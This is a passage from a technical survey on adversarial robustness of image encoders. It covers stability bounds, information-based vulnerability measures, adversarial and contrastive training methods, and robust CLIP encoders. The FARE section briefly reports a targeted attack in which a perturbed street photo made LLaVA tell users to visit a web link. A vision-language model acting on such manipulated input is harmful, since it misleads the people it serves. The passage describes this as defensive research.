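The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a weighted sum by the product of the two lengths. Label $y$ therefore stays ahead of every other label if

$$\|v\|_2 < \min_{j\ne y}\frac{m_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

Suppose the margin over the closest rival is 2.0 and the difference between the two sets of weights has length 1.6. Then no shift shorter than $2.0/1.6 = 1.25$ can put the rival ahead. The published theorem also allows a shift equal to this limit, but the two outputs can tie there.

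This condition doesn't depend on the scale of the representation. Dividing the encoder's output by 1,000 and multiplying the head's weights by 1,000 makes both the shift and the limit 1,000 times smaller.

The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. In the example, a shift of length 2 lowers the margin to −1.2 if it points in the worst direction, but leaves it at 2.0 if it is perpendicular to the weight difference. Nern and colleagues froze an encoder from a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a linear head on it for CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 8/255, the classifier was right on 42.2% of the test images, but only 13.4% of the images met the condition (an appendix gives 11.3%). The condition did best with an ImageNet encoder and a set of landscape photographs, at a radius of only 1/255, where robust accuracy was 85.3% and 56.2% of the images met the condition.

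Every image that met the condition also resisted the attack. This agrees with the theorem but doesn't certify those images, because PGD may not have found the largest shift. Nern and colleagues suggest that attacks on an encoder could lead to robustness guarantees for classifiers that use it, but a guarantee would need an upper bound on the shift.

### How loose the loss bound is

A related theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. For cross-entropy and a linear head,

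$$\text{loss under attack} - \text{standard loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_j\|W_j\|_2\;\mathrm{AS}(g),$$

where both losses are averages over the same images as the sensitivity score. The score doesn't depend on the labels, so the same encoder measurement serves for any labelling of those images.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier on the CIFAR-100 encoder, the longest set of weights had length 4.4 and the score was 0.98. Under the bound, the attack could raise the loss by at most $2 \times 4.4 \times 0.98$, or about 8.6. It raised the loss by 0.74, from about 0.8 to about 1.55. A rise of 8.6 would have left the classifier with a typical confidence of less than 0.01% in the correct label, far worse than guessing, so the bound by itself doesn't show that the classifier has any robustness.

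The proof combines several worst cases that rarely occur together. It assumes that the shift lowers the correct label's output as far as possible while raising the other outputs just as far. It uses the longest weight vector for every label. It also assumes that the change that moves the representation most also increases the loss most, although these may be different changes.

The head still affects robustness, as the bound implies. When Nern and colleagues penalised large weights while training the head, the length of the longest weight vector fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46. The encoder was the same in both cases, so its score was too.

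The formula also shows why a low score means little unless we know the size of the head's weights. If we divide this encoder's output by 1,000, the score falls to 0.00098, but the head then needs weights of length 4,400 to give the same outputs, so the bound is still 8.6.

### Information that survives an attack

Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by measuring information instead of distance. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between $X$ and $Z$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred gives $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and learning which of ten occurred gives 2.30 nats.

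The adversary now changes the whole collection of inputs, moving each one by at most $\varepsilon$. If $X$ stands for the original inputs and $X'$ for the changed ones, the representation vulnerability of an encoder $g$ is the largest fall in information that the adversary can cause:

$$\mathrm{RV}_\varepsilon(g) = I(X;g(X)) - \min_{X'} I(X';g(X')).$$

Strictly, the minimum is a limit that the adversary might get arbitrarily close to without reaching. Zhu and colleagues define the permitted collections as a ball in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the farthest any input has to move to turn one distribution into another.

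Take four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and an encoder that returns only the sign.

| Radius | What the adversary does | Information left | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1.5 | Moves −1 to 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | Makes every input positive | 0 | 0.69 |

Moving −1 to 0.5 makes three of the four signs positive, so the sign becomes easier to guess and gives less information. With a radius of 2.5, the adversary can make the encoder's output constant.

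Low vulnerability is not enough, because a constant encoder has zero vulnerability if it has no information to lose. The information that remains under attack matters more, and Zhu and colleagues also train encoders to maximise it.

They prove a close link with robust accuracy in one simple case: two classes with Gaussian inputs, and an encoder that returns the sign of a weighted sum. There, a vulnerability of 0.13 nats means that robust accuracy is between 25 and 50 percentage points below standard accuracy. (The published theorem prints its two limits in the wrong order, and this range follows from the calculation in the proof.)

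### A ceiling on robust accuracy

For any encoder and any type of head, Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on adversarial risk, which is the robust error under the strongest possible attack. With $k$ equally common labels,

$$\text{adversarial risk} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I_{\text{worst}}+\ln 2}{\ln k},$$

where $I_{\text{worst}}$ is the information left after the adversary has done its worst. The proof has three steps:

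1. The adversarial risk is at least the error on any permitted collection of changed inputs, including the one that leaves the least information.
2. The head sees only the representation, so its prediction can't contain more information about the label than the representation contains about the changed input.
3. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns a shortage of information about the label into a minimum error rate.

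Their most informative adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet121, had an estimated 1.08 nats left in the worst case. With ten classes, the ceiling on its robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1.08+0.693}{2.303} \approx 77.0\%.$$

The theorem uses a simplified form of Fano's inequality. The full form gives lower ceilings for ten classes:

| Worst-case information | Ceiling in the theorem | Ceiling from the full inequality |
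|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.50 | 51.8% | 49.5% |
| 1.08 | 77.0% | 71.5% |
| 1.61 | 100% | 86.5% |

A head with no information can only guess, so 10% is correct for the first row. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary networks had worst-case information close to zero. The ceiling on these networks' accuracy under attack was about 30%, and their measured accuracy was close to zero. For adversarially trained networks, the ceiling was about 75% and the measured accuracy about 50%.

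A high ceiling doesn't guarantee that a good classifier exists, because the information is about the inputs, not the labels. Suppose an encoder outputs only which of 100 equally common background shades a picture has, and no permitted change to the picture can alter that output. The encoder keeps 4.6 nats under attack, which is more than enough to remove the ceiling. But if the background is unrelated to the animal in the picture, a head using this output can identify the animal no better than by guessing.

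The information is also about the changed inputs rather than the original ones. In the example with four numbers, an adversary with a radius of 2.5 can reverse the sign of every input. A classifier that predicts the original label from the sign is then always wrong, but the encoder's output still carries 0.69 nats about the changed input. The definition counts this encoder as vulnerable only because the same adversary could also make every sign positive.

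### Infinite information and finite estimates

A more basic problem with the definition is that the true mutual information is infinite for a typical network with continuous inputs and outputs. For example, if an encoder divides an input spread evenly between 0 and 1 by 1,000, each further decimal place of the output reveals another digit of the input and adds 2.30 nats, without limit.

*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the information between an input and its representation is infinite when both are continuous and the function linking them is continuous on some region. For networks whose units always rise with their input, such as sigmoids, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) finds that this information is infinite if the inputs are continuous, and a constant that doesn't depend on the network's parameters if they are discrete.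 *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the network can keep almost everything about the input in arbitrarily fine variations of its output, even when a layer has few units.

Image files contain whole numbers, so strictly they are discrete, though *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) argues that a continuous model suits data with so many dimensions. Neither choice does much to distinguish robust encoders from non-robust ones. If an encoder gives each of 10,000 equally likely test images a different vector, the vector identifies the image and so carries $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats of information about it, whether or not the encoder is robust.

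With continuous inputs, representation vulnerability is also infinite. The adversary can round every colour value to a coarse grid, which leaves a finite number of possible images and so a finite amount of information. Subtracting that from the infinite information before the attack still gives infinity, so good and bad encoders get the same vulnerability. The theorem still holds because it uses only the information left after the attack, which is finite.

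The estimates that Zhu and colleagues report for unattacked images are at most 1.75 nats. They come from a second network, $T$, which gives a score to each pair of an image and a vector. Training raises

$$\text{average of } T \text{ over true pairs} \;-\; \ln\big(\text{average of } e^{T} \text{ over random pairs}\big).$$

The true information is the highest value that any function $T$ could reach. A particular network cannot exceed that value, so apart from sampling error its estimate is a lower bound that depends on the network chosen. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) lists this dependence among the general problems of such estimates.

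An estimate that is too low gives a ceiling that is too low, so a head on the DenseNet121 encoder might exceed 77% without contradicting the theorem. The estimate could also be too high, because PGD, which is used to find the minimum over changed inputs, may miss the most harmful changes. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the 77% that even adversarially trained networks have representations too fragile for a satisfactory classifier, but the estimate cannot support such a firm limit.

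One remedy is to add random noise to the representation, which hides the fine variations and makes the information finite. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* explains that the information then has a geometric meaning, because it falls when the noisy vectors of different inputs overlap more. But if the amount of noise is fixed, dividing the encoder's output by 1,000 makes the vectors overlap, so the measure depends on scale again.

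### What adversarial training does to a representation

The estimates can be useful for comparing networks even if they are not true amounts of information. Zhu and colleagues measured vulnerability on CIFAR-10 for several network designs, including VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, after ordinary training and after adversarial training at 2/255 or 8/255. Networks with lower vulnerability generally had a smaller gap between standard and robust accuracy. The researchers show this in a plot but give no correlation coefficient.

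They took the representation from the logit layer, whose ten outputs directly determine the label, so a link between the stability of those outputs and the stability of the label is not surprising. It is weaker evidence about the vector of hundreds of numbers that someone would reuse for another task. In one small network, they also examined the second layer and found that individual units there were less vulnerable after adversarial training too.

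Nern and colleagues measured the sensitivity of the layer just below the head in a small network that estimates the orientation of simple shapes. At an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, the score was 2.29 after adversarial training, 23.80 after ordinary training and 29.25 without training. The networks shared a design with normalisation in every layer, which limits differences in scale but may not remove them.

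These scores measure whether similar images get similar vectors. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested the reverse, whether images with similar vectors look alike. An encoder that gives every image the same vector would pass the first test perfectly but fail the second completely, because images that look nothing alike would share a vector.

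They compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with ones adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes, on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet, and took the representation from the layer below the head. Their method, called representation inversion, starts from a source image $x_1$ and looks for a change that gives it the representation of an unrelated target image $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \|g(x_1+\delta)-g(x_2)\|_2.$$

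With the ordinary encoder, the resulting image usually still looked like the source, although its representation nearly matched the target's. With the robust encoder, the image looked like the target, whichever source the search started from. This also worked when the search started from random noise, and for targets from classes the network had never seen in training. Ilyas and colleagues used the same procedure to build training images with non-robust features removed.

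Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far they could move the source image to match the target's representation. They divided the remaining distance between the two representations by the length of the target's, which removes the effect of scale. A small change to the source image was enough for a close match with the ordinary encoder, but the robust encoder required changes much larger than its training radius. Adversarial training had therefore affected the representation of changes well beyond the small perturbations used in training.

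The inversions also show why an ordinary encoder is a poor base for a robust classifier. If a slightly altered picture of a dog has exactly the same representation as a picture of a cat, every head gives both pictures the same label, however it is trained. In practice the match is only close, so a head could in principle separate the two vectors, but its boundary would have to pass through a very narrow gap. The encoder with the factor of 100 was different because its first output always kept the two classes apart.

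Robust training also changed individual entries of the representation. Engstrom and colleagues altered images to make one entry as large as possible. With the robust encoder, this produced recognisable patterns such as stripes, and the same entry gave the same pattern from different starting images. With the ordinary encoder, the results mostly looked meaningless.

Much of this evidence is pictures that readers judge by eye. The distance measurements are more objective, but they depend on a gradient search, which may have missed pictures that look like the source but have the target's representation.

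## Training an encoder to be robust

Adversarial training of a classifier compares the network's output on an attacked image with the correct label. For an encoder, the comparison is between vectors:

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(g(x+\delta),\, r(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ measures the distance between two vectors, and the target $r(x)$ is the vector that the encoder should produce for $x$ even under attack. PGD can search for the worst change as before.

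If the target is the encoder's own output on the unchanged image, $g(x)$, a constant encoder reaches a loss of zero, so training needs something else to keep the representation useful. Some methods add a classification loss, which requires labels. Others, which need no labels, reward the encoder for giving different images different vectors or take the target from an encoder that already works.

### Adding a stability term to classifier training

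Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from a loss with three terms:

$$\alpha L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \beta L(\theta, x, y) + \gamma D\big(g(x+\delta),\, g(x)\big).$$

The first two terms are the classification losses on the attacked and unchanged images, and the third penalises any change in the representation. TRADES has a similar stability term, but one that compares the network's final confidences.

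They found that the gradients of the stability term and the classification loss often conflict. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step that lowers one loss by moving against its gradient then raises the other, as in the earlier example of two equally bad changes to an image. With the basic loss, over 40% of the network's parameters had conflicting gradients.

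The conflict comes mainly from the half of the stability term that pulls the unchanged image's representation toward the attacked image's. For example, an entry of the representation might separate cats from dogs, and an attack might lower it from 1 to 0.2. Training can close this gap by raising the attacked value, which repairs the damage, or by lowering the value for the unchanged image, which makes the entry less useful. Waseda and colleagues found that the conflict was strong when they kept only the pull on the unchanged image and largely disappeared when they kept only the pull on the attacked image.

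Their method, AR-AT, therefore uses a stop-gradient, which treats $g(x)$ as a constant in the stability term. The classification loss can still change $g(x)$.

AR-AT also changes batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. If a unit averages 1 on unchanged images and 3 on attacked ones, a batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 2, which matches neither kind. AR-AT uses separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image during training, and at test time it applies the layers for attacked images to every input.

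The table shows how each change affects a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. The last column gives the cosine between the classification and stability gradients, which is negative when they conflict overall.

| Change to the basic loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 46.5% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.5% | 45.2% | 0.68 |
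| Separate normalisation | 84.4% | 48.0% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.5% | 49.3% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient brought the gradients into agreement, but both accuracies fell. Waseda and colleagues explain that it also removes half of the pull between the two vectors, which lets them drift further apart. Across two networks and two datasets, the stop-gradient alone improved both accuracies in only two of the four cases, while separate normalisation helped in all four. On a wide network, separate normalisation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41.2% to 47.3%, and adding the stop-gradient raised it only 0.7 points more. Gradient conflict therefore explains some of the lost robustness, but less than the shared normalisation does.

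The normalisation layers also matter a great deal at test time. Switching a trained AR-AT network to the normalisation layers for unchanged images, with every other parameter the same, raised its standard accuracy from 87.9% to 92.8% but reduced its accuracy under PGD from 52.1% to 2.0%.

The full method also adds a small predictor network, which estimates $g(x)$ from $g(x+\delta)$ and makes training steadier. The comparison below includes LBGAT, which trains a network to match its outputs on attacked images to a separate ordinary network's outputs on the unchanged images.

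| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, standard | ResNet-18, robust | WideResNet-34-10, standard | WideResNet-34-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8% | 42.4% | 86.1% | 46.3% |
| TRADES | 81.3% | 48.5% | 84.3% | 51.8% |
| LBGAT | 85.0% | 48.9% | 88.2% | 52.6% |
| AR-AT | 87.8% | 49.0% | 90.9% | 50.8% |
| AR-AT, parameters averaged over training | 86.4% | 50.3% | 90.1% | 54.0% |

AR-AT's clearest gain is in standard accuracy, where it beats TRADES by more than 6 points on both networks. Its advantage in robust accuracy is doubtful. On the wide network, it beats TRADES only with parameter averaging, which was not applied to TRADES in this comparison. Huang and colleagues trained the same network design with TRADES and reached 55.3% robust accuracy.

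The basic loss produced the most stable representation, but it separated the classes less clearly than AR-AT did. Its vectors for attacked and unchanged images had an average cosine similarity of 0.9985, compared with 0.945 for AR-AT. Waseda and colleagues also point out that transformers usually have no batch normalisation, so AR-AT may not apply to them directly.

*MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) adds two terms to the TRADES or MART loss. The first raises the cosine similarity between the vectors for an image and its attacked version, and the second pulls the vectors for images of the same class together and pushes those for different classes apart. Both terms act on a compressed copy of the representation, which is used only during training. The second term has a weight of 0.00001, so it probably contributes little.

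The gains were mostly small. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network, adding MOREL to TRADES raised standard accuracy from 84.7% to 85.4% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.3% to 55.5%. On CIFAR-100, it raised MART's standard accuracy from 56.5% to 61.6% and its accuracy under PGD from 31.8% to 32.8%, but it made TRADES about a point less robust. MOREL also reduced the decline late in training. Hotegni and Peitz used a batch size of 8 and their own learning rate for MOREL but the original settings for the other methods, so the settings may account for some of these differences.

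### Maximising the information that survives

Zhu and colleagues train an encoder without labels by rewarding it for information about the image. Their objective is the information in the representation minus $\beta$ times its vulnerability. With $\beta = 1$, the information before the attack cancels out, leaving

$$\max_g \; \min_{X'} \; I\big(X';\, g(X')\big),$$

where $X'$ is again the collection of changed inputs. The encoder and the adversary have swapped the usual roles, because the encoder now maximises and the adversary minimises. A constant encoder carries no information, so it is a bad solution.

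Since the true information can be infinite, training uses the estimate from a scoring network described in the previous section. It repeatedly updates three things:

1. The scoring network changes to raise its estimate of the information.
2. PGD changes the images, within the radius, to lower the estimate.
3. The encoder's parameters change to raise it again.

To test the encoder, Zhu and colleagues froze it and trained a two-layer head on its 64-number output, using the CIFAR-10 labels. They trained an ordinary head on unchanged images and a robust head on attacked ones. The ordinary encoder comes from an earlier method that maximises information without an adversary.

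| Encoder | Head | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary | Robust | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Robust | Ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Robust | Ordinary, stopped early | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Robust | Robust | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Supervised adversarial training of the whole network | | 70.7% | 40.5% |

A robust head could not make up for an ordinary encoder. The combination reached only 15.1% robust accuracy, and the robust head cut standard accuracy almost in half. An ordinary head on the robust encoder had about the same robust accuracy and more than twice the standard accuracy.

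The head still made a large difference. Stopping its ordinary training when robust accuracy peaked left that accuracy at 27.5% instead of 14.1%, only 4 points below the robust head. The encoder was the same in both cases, so the longer training had apparently made the head rely on parts of the representation that an attack can change.

The robust encoder also gave higher standard accuracy than the ordinary one on CIFAR-10, though not on MNIST. Even the best combination had robust accuracy 9 points lower than supervised adversarial training, and with a linear head the gap was 15 points. The network was small and reached only 86.3% standard accuracy after ordinary supervised training. PGD was the only test attack, so a stronger attack might change these gaps.

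### How robust ordinary self-supervised encoders are

Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without human labels, using a task built from the images. In contrastive learning, a common version, the training program makes two random views of each image by cropping it, changing its colours or blurring it. The encoder learns to give the two views similar vectors and to give views of different images dissimilar vectors. Other methods use only the matching pairs and rely on other ways to keep the encoder from giving every image the same vector.

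This training teaches an encoder to ignore some changes, so it might also help against attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. None of these encoders had been adversarially trained. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for five of the ResNet-50 networks. The average covers 34 attack settings, and the last two columns show results for 40-step PGD.

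| Training | Unchanged | Average under attack | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.6% | 0.8% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.8% | 0.5% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.4% | 0.3% |

(The paper gives the two radii as 0.25 and 1, and the accuracies make sense only if these are steps out of 255.)

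Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than supervised ones on ImageNet. Averaged across attacks, four of the seven self-supervised encoders score above the supervised network, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR score slightly below it. These averages include very weak attacks, such as one that changes a single pixel and leaves the supervised network with 73.3% accuracy. An attacker would choose the strongest attack, and in the study's full results, every ResNet-50 encoder has 1.5% accuracy or less under PGD at a radius of 1/255. A larger transformer trained with DINO did best, at about 8%. Adversarially trained networks reach almost 60% on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255.

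The advantage also disappeared in one test on new tasks. With a linear head on a frozen encoder, FGSM at the smaller radius cut the supervised network's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.4% to 42.8%. The self-supervised networks fell to between 19.4% and 37.9%, although most had started higher. Training without labels can change how an encoder responds to weak attacks, but an encoder needs adversarial training to withstand strong ones.

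### Adversarial contrastive learning

Contrastive learning gives the adversary a loss to raise without any label. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two views of one image, and let $c$ be the cosine between the vectors for two views. A common contrastive loss is

$$\ell(x_1, x_2) = -\ln\frac{e^{c(x_1,x_2)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c(x_1,x_j)/\tau}},$$

where the sum covers $x_2$ and the views of other images, and $\tau$ is a constant. It is cross-entropy for the task of picking out the matching view.

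With one other image and $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is 0.18 if the matching view has a cosine of 0.9 and the other image has a cosine of 0.1. If an attack changes these cosines to 0.3 and 0.5, the other image looks like the better match and the loss rises to 0.91. PGD can search for such an attack.

RoCL, which Kim, Tack and Hwang proposed in 2020, trains on images attacked in this way. ACL, from Jiang and colleagues in the same year, keeps the ordinary contrastive loss and adds one on attacked views:

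$$\ell(x_1, x_2) + \ell(x_1+\delta_1,\; x_2+\delta_2).$$

It attacks both views, so each training step needs two PGD searches. Like AR-AT, it uses separate normalisation layers for attacked and unchanged images.

In 2023, Luo, Wang and Wang found that changing the images either too much or too little when making the random views reduces robustness. Their method, DYNACL, adjusts the strength of the changes during training. A later version by Xu and colleagues, DYNACL-AIR, adds a term that rewards stability under attack.

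Fang, He and colleagues (2025), in *3SAT*, drop the random views from the adversarial part altogether. If one view shows a dog's face and the other its tail, ACL asks the encoder to match an attacked face to an attacked tail. The 3SAT method asks it to match the attacked photograph to the same photograph without the attack:

$$d(x_1, x_2) + s(t)\,\max_{\delta\in S} d(x,\, x+\delta).$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two vectors scaled to length 1, one of which comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and $x$ is the original image. The second term is easy to reduce because an image and its attacked version are so similar, and early in training this can make the encoder collapse towards a useless solution. The weight $s(t)$ therefore stays at 0 during a warm-up, then rises steadily to 1. In a run of 1,000 epochs with a warm-up of 200, it reaches 0.5 at epoch 600. On CIFAR-100,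 this warm-up raised standard accuracy from 51.1% to 57.9% and robust accuracy from 25.0% to 28.0%.

3SAT needs only one attack per training step, so it trained in 14.3 hours, compared with 29.4 for DYNACL. It also uses a single set of normalisation layers. When Fang and colleagues tried separate layers, those for unchanged images gave 85.7% standard and 15.6% robust accuracy, and those for attacked images gave 72.4% and 38.4%. Waseda and colleagues found that separate layers improved both accuracies, but they trained a classifier with labels, so the best choice may depend on the rest of the loss.

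### Comparison with supervised adversarial training

Fang and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 encoders and AutoAttack. In one test, they froze the encoder and trained an ordinary linear head. In another, they continued adversarial training of the whole network using labels.

| Method | Frozen encoder, standard | Frozen encoder, robust | Whole network, standard | Whole network, robust |
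|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 77.9% | 26.1% | 78.5% | 45.0% |
| ACL | 79.3% | 37.6% | 82.1% | 49.5% |
| DYNACL | 77.4% | 45.0% | 81.8% | 50.5% |
| DYNACL-AIR | 78.1% | 45.2% | 82.1% | 50.6% |
| 3SAT | 89.1% | 49.7% | 93.6% | 66.8% |

The frozen test is a better measure of the encoder. DYNACL's encoder gave 19 points more robust accuracy than RoCL's when frozen, but only 5.5 points more after the whole network was trained further. Much of the robustness in the last column comes from training with labels.

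Before 3SAT, the best self-supervised figure was 50.60%, which Fang and colleagues compare with 55.54% for the best supervised ResNet-18. The comparison is unequal because Sehwag and colleagues also trained the supervised network on generated images. Without extra images, the supervised ResNet-18 networks of Waseda and colleagues reached 42.4% with PGD training and 48.5% with TRADES, both below 50.60%, though the training settings differed. The 5-point gap may therefore come from the extra data rather than any weakness of self-supervised training.

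If confirmed, 3SAT's 66.8% would reverse the gap, putting it 11 points ahead of the best supervised ResNet-18. It would also nearly match the 67.3% that Wang and colleagues got from a larger network and 20 million generated images, with higher standard accuracy. That would be remarkable for a small network trained on 50,000 images, so the result needs independent confirmation. The results with a frozen encoder are more modest. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, 3SAT was only 0.5 points more robust than DYNACL-AIR, although its standard accuracy was almost 12 points higher.

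### Making a pretrained encoder robust

Adversarial training from scratch takes a great deal of compute for the largest encoders, and other systems may already depend on their outputs. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has an image encoder $g_0$ and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space. In zero-shot classification, CLIP classifies a picture without further training by comparing the picture's vector with those of phrases such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and picking the phrase with the highest cosine similarity. Vision-language models such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo instead pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, which describes the picture or answers questions about it.

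TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses labeled images to make the image encoder robust. It treats the cosines between an image's vector and the vectors of the phrases for ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the outputs of a classifier. It keeps the text vectors fixed and runs ordinary adversarial training on the image encoder with a cross-entropy loss.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues identify two weaknesses of this approach in *Robust CLIP* (2024). The loss involves only ImageNet's classes, so training may distort the vectors for anything else. The loss also uses only cosines, which don't depend on a vector's length. Training could double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss, but LLaVA uses the vectors without rescaling them, so its answers might get worse.

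Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. A replacement encoder $g$ should give unchanged images the same vectors as the original encoder, so that existing systems keep working, and it should give attacked images those vectors too. One loss covers both aims:

$$\min_g \sum_i \max_{\delta\in S} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g_0(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

If the inner maximum for an image is $M$, the new encoder maps every attacked version to a vector within $\sqrt{M}$ of the original encoder's vector for the unchanged image. The adversary may also choose $\delta = 0$, so the new encoder's vector for the unchanged image is within $\sqrt{M}$ too. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new encoder's output by at most $2\sqrt{M}$. If $M$ is 0.04, for example, these two bounds are 0.2 and 0.4. The original encoder stays frozen, so training the new encoder to match it cannot degrade it, much as with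 AR-AT's stop-gradient. A constant encoder would have a high loss because different images have different targets.

Zero-shot classification depends on cosines, and Schlarmann and colleagues prove that these change little if the vectors do. For a text vector $t$,

$$|\cos(g(x),t) - \cos(g_0(x),t)| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|g(x)-g_0(x)\|_2}{\max(\|g(x)\|_2,\,\|g_0(x)\|_2)}.$$

If two image vectors are 0.5 apart and the longer has length 10, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. The predicted class then stays the same if its cosine was more than 0.2 above the next highest. The inequality holds for any two image vectors, including when one comes from an attacked image.

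Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with FARE and TeCoA for two passes through ImageNet using 10-step PGD, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They then put the new encoders into LLaVA without changing the rest of the system. The attacks targeted the whole system. The figures are average scores on two image-captioning and two question-answering tasks, not percentages.

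| Image encoder and training radius | Unchanged | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE kept much more of the original performance than TeCoA. It was also more robust on average, but this advantage was smaller and less consistent. TeCoA was slightly more robust on one of the question-answering tasks when both encoders were trained at 4/255. In OpenFlamingo, the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255 scored 13.3 under the larger attack, and the FARE encoder trained at 2/255 scored 11.9.

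The larger training radius mattered most against attackers who want a particular output. With the original CLIP, a slightly altered picture of a busy street made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web link. LLaVA still described the street when it used the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. Only the encoders trained at that radius fully resisted such attacks at 4/255. Attacks of that size still cut the system's average score from 65.0 to 26.3, so its descriptions and answers were often much worse even when the attacker could not dictate them.

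## Building a robust classifier on a pretrained encoder

A robust encoder still needs a head for each new task, and training that head carelessly can destroy the robustness. The builder has to choose an encoder, which parameters to train, and whether to train them on unchanged or attacked images. The builder then has to test the finished classifier by attacking the encoder and head together.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, compared six ways of fine-tuning two image transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B. They used two pretrained versions of each, an ordinary ImageNet model and a robust one adversarially trained on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. They trained on the new task with 7-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with 10-step PGD at the same radius.

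| Method | What it trains besides the head |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every parameter |
| Adapter | Small extra modules in each layer |
| LoRA | Low-rank additions to some weight matrices |
| Bias | Only the constants that layers add to their outputs |
| Visual prompt tuning (VPT) | Extra input vectors for each attention layer |
| Linear probing | Nothing |

LoRA keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 16, then $B$ and $A$ have 24,576 entries between them, about 4% as many as $W$.

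### Choose the encoder

The table gives robust accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning of ViT-B. Caltech256 is a set of photographs in 257 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary encoder | CIFAR-10, robust encoder | Caltech256, ordinary encoder | Caltech256, robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.5% | 51.6% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Adapter | 29.1% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 46.5% |
| LoRA | 47.7% | 56.3% | 1.1% | 45.2% |
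| Bias | 31.2% | 52.9% | 16.1% | 47.2% |
| VPT | 31.4% | 54.3% | 9.9% | 46.8% |
| Linear probing | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.5% | 48.2% |

The robust encoder did better in every row and also with Swin-B. Adversarial linear probing on an ordinary encoder never exceeded 1.6% on either dataset with either design. Zhu and colleagues had also found that a robust head could not make a classifier with an ordinary encoder robust.

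The choice of encoder mattered least for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the gap was about 1 point for ViT-B and 7 for Swin-B. Full fine-tuning can change the encoder substantially, and CIFAR-10 provides 50,000 training images for this. On Caltech256, which had under 15,000, the robust encoder led by 11 points for ViT-B and 14 for Swin-B. The LoRA result of 1.1% on Caltech256 comes from a failed training run, since standard accuracy was only 1.0%, so it is weak evidence of how LoRA would perform with better settings.

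Ordinary pretraining on a larger dataset did not help. Hua and colleagues also started from a CLIP encoder, which had learned from far more images than the ImageNet encoder. After full adversarial fine-tuning, it reached 45.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech256, both lower than the ordinary ImageNet encoder's results.

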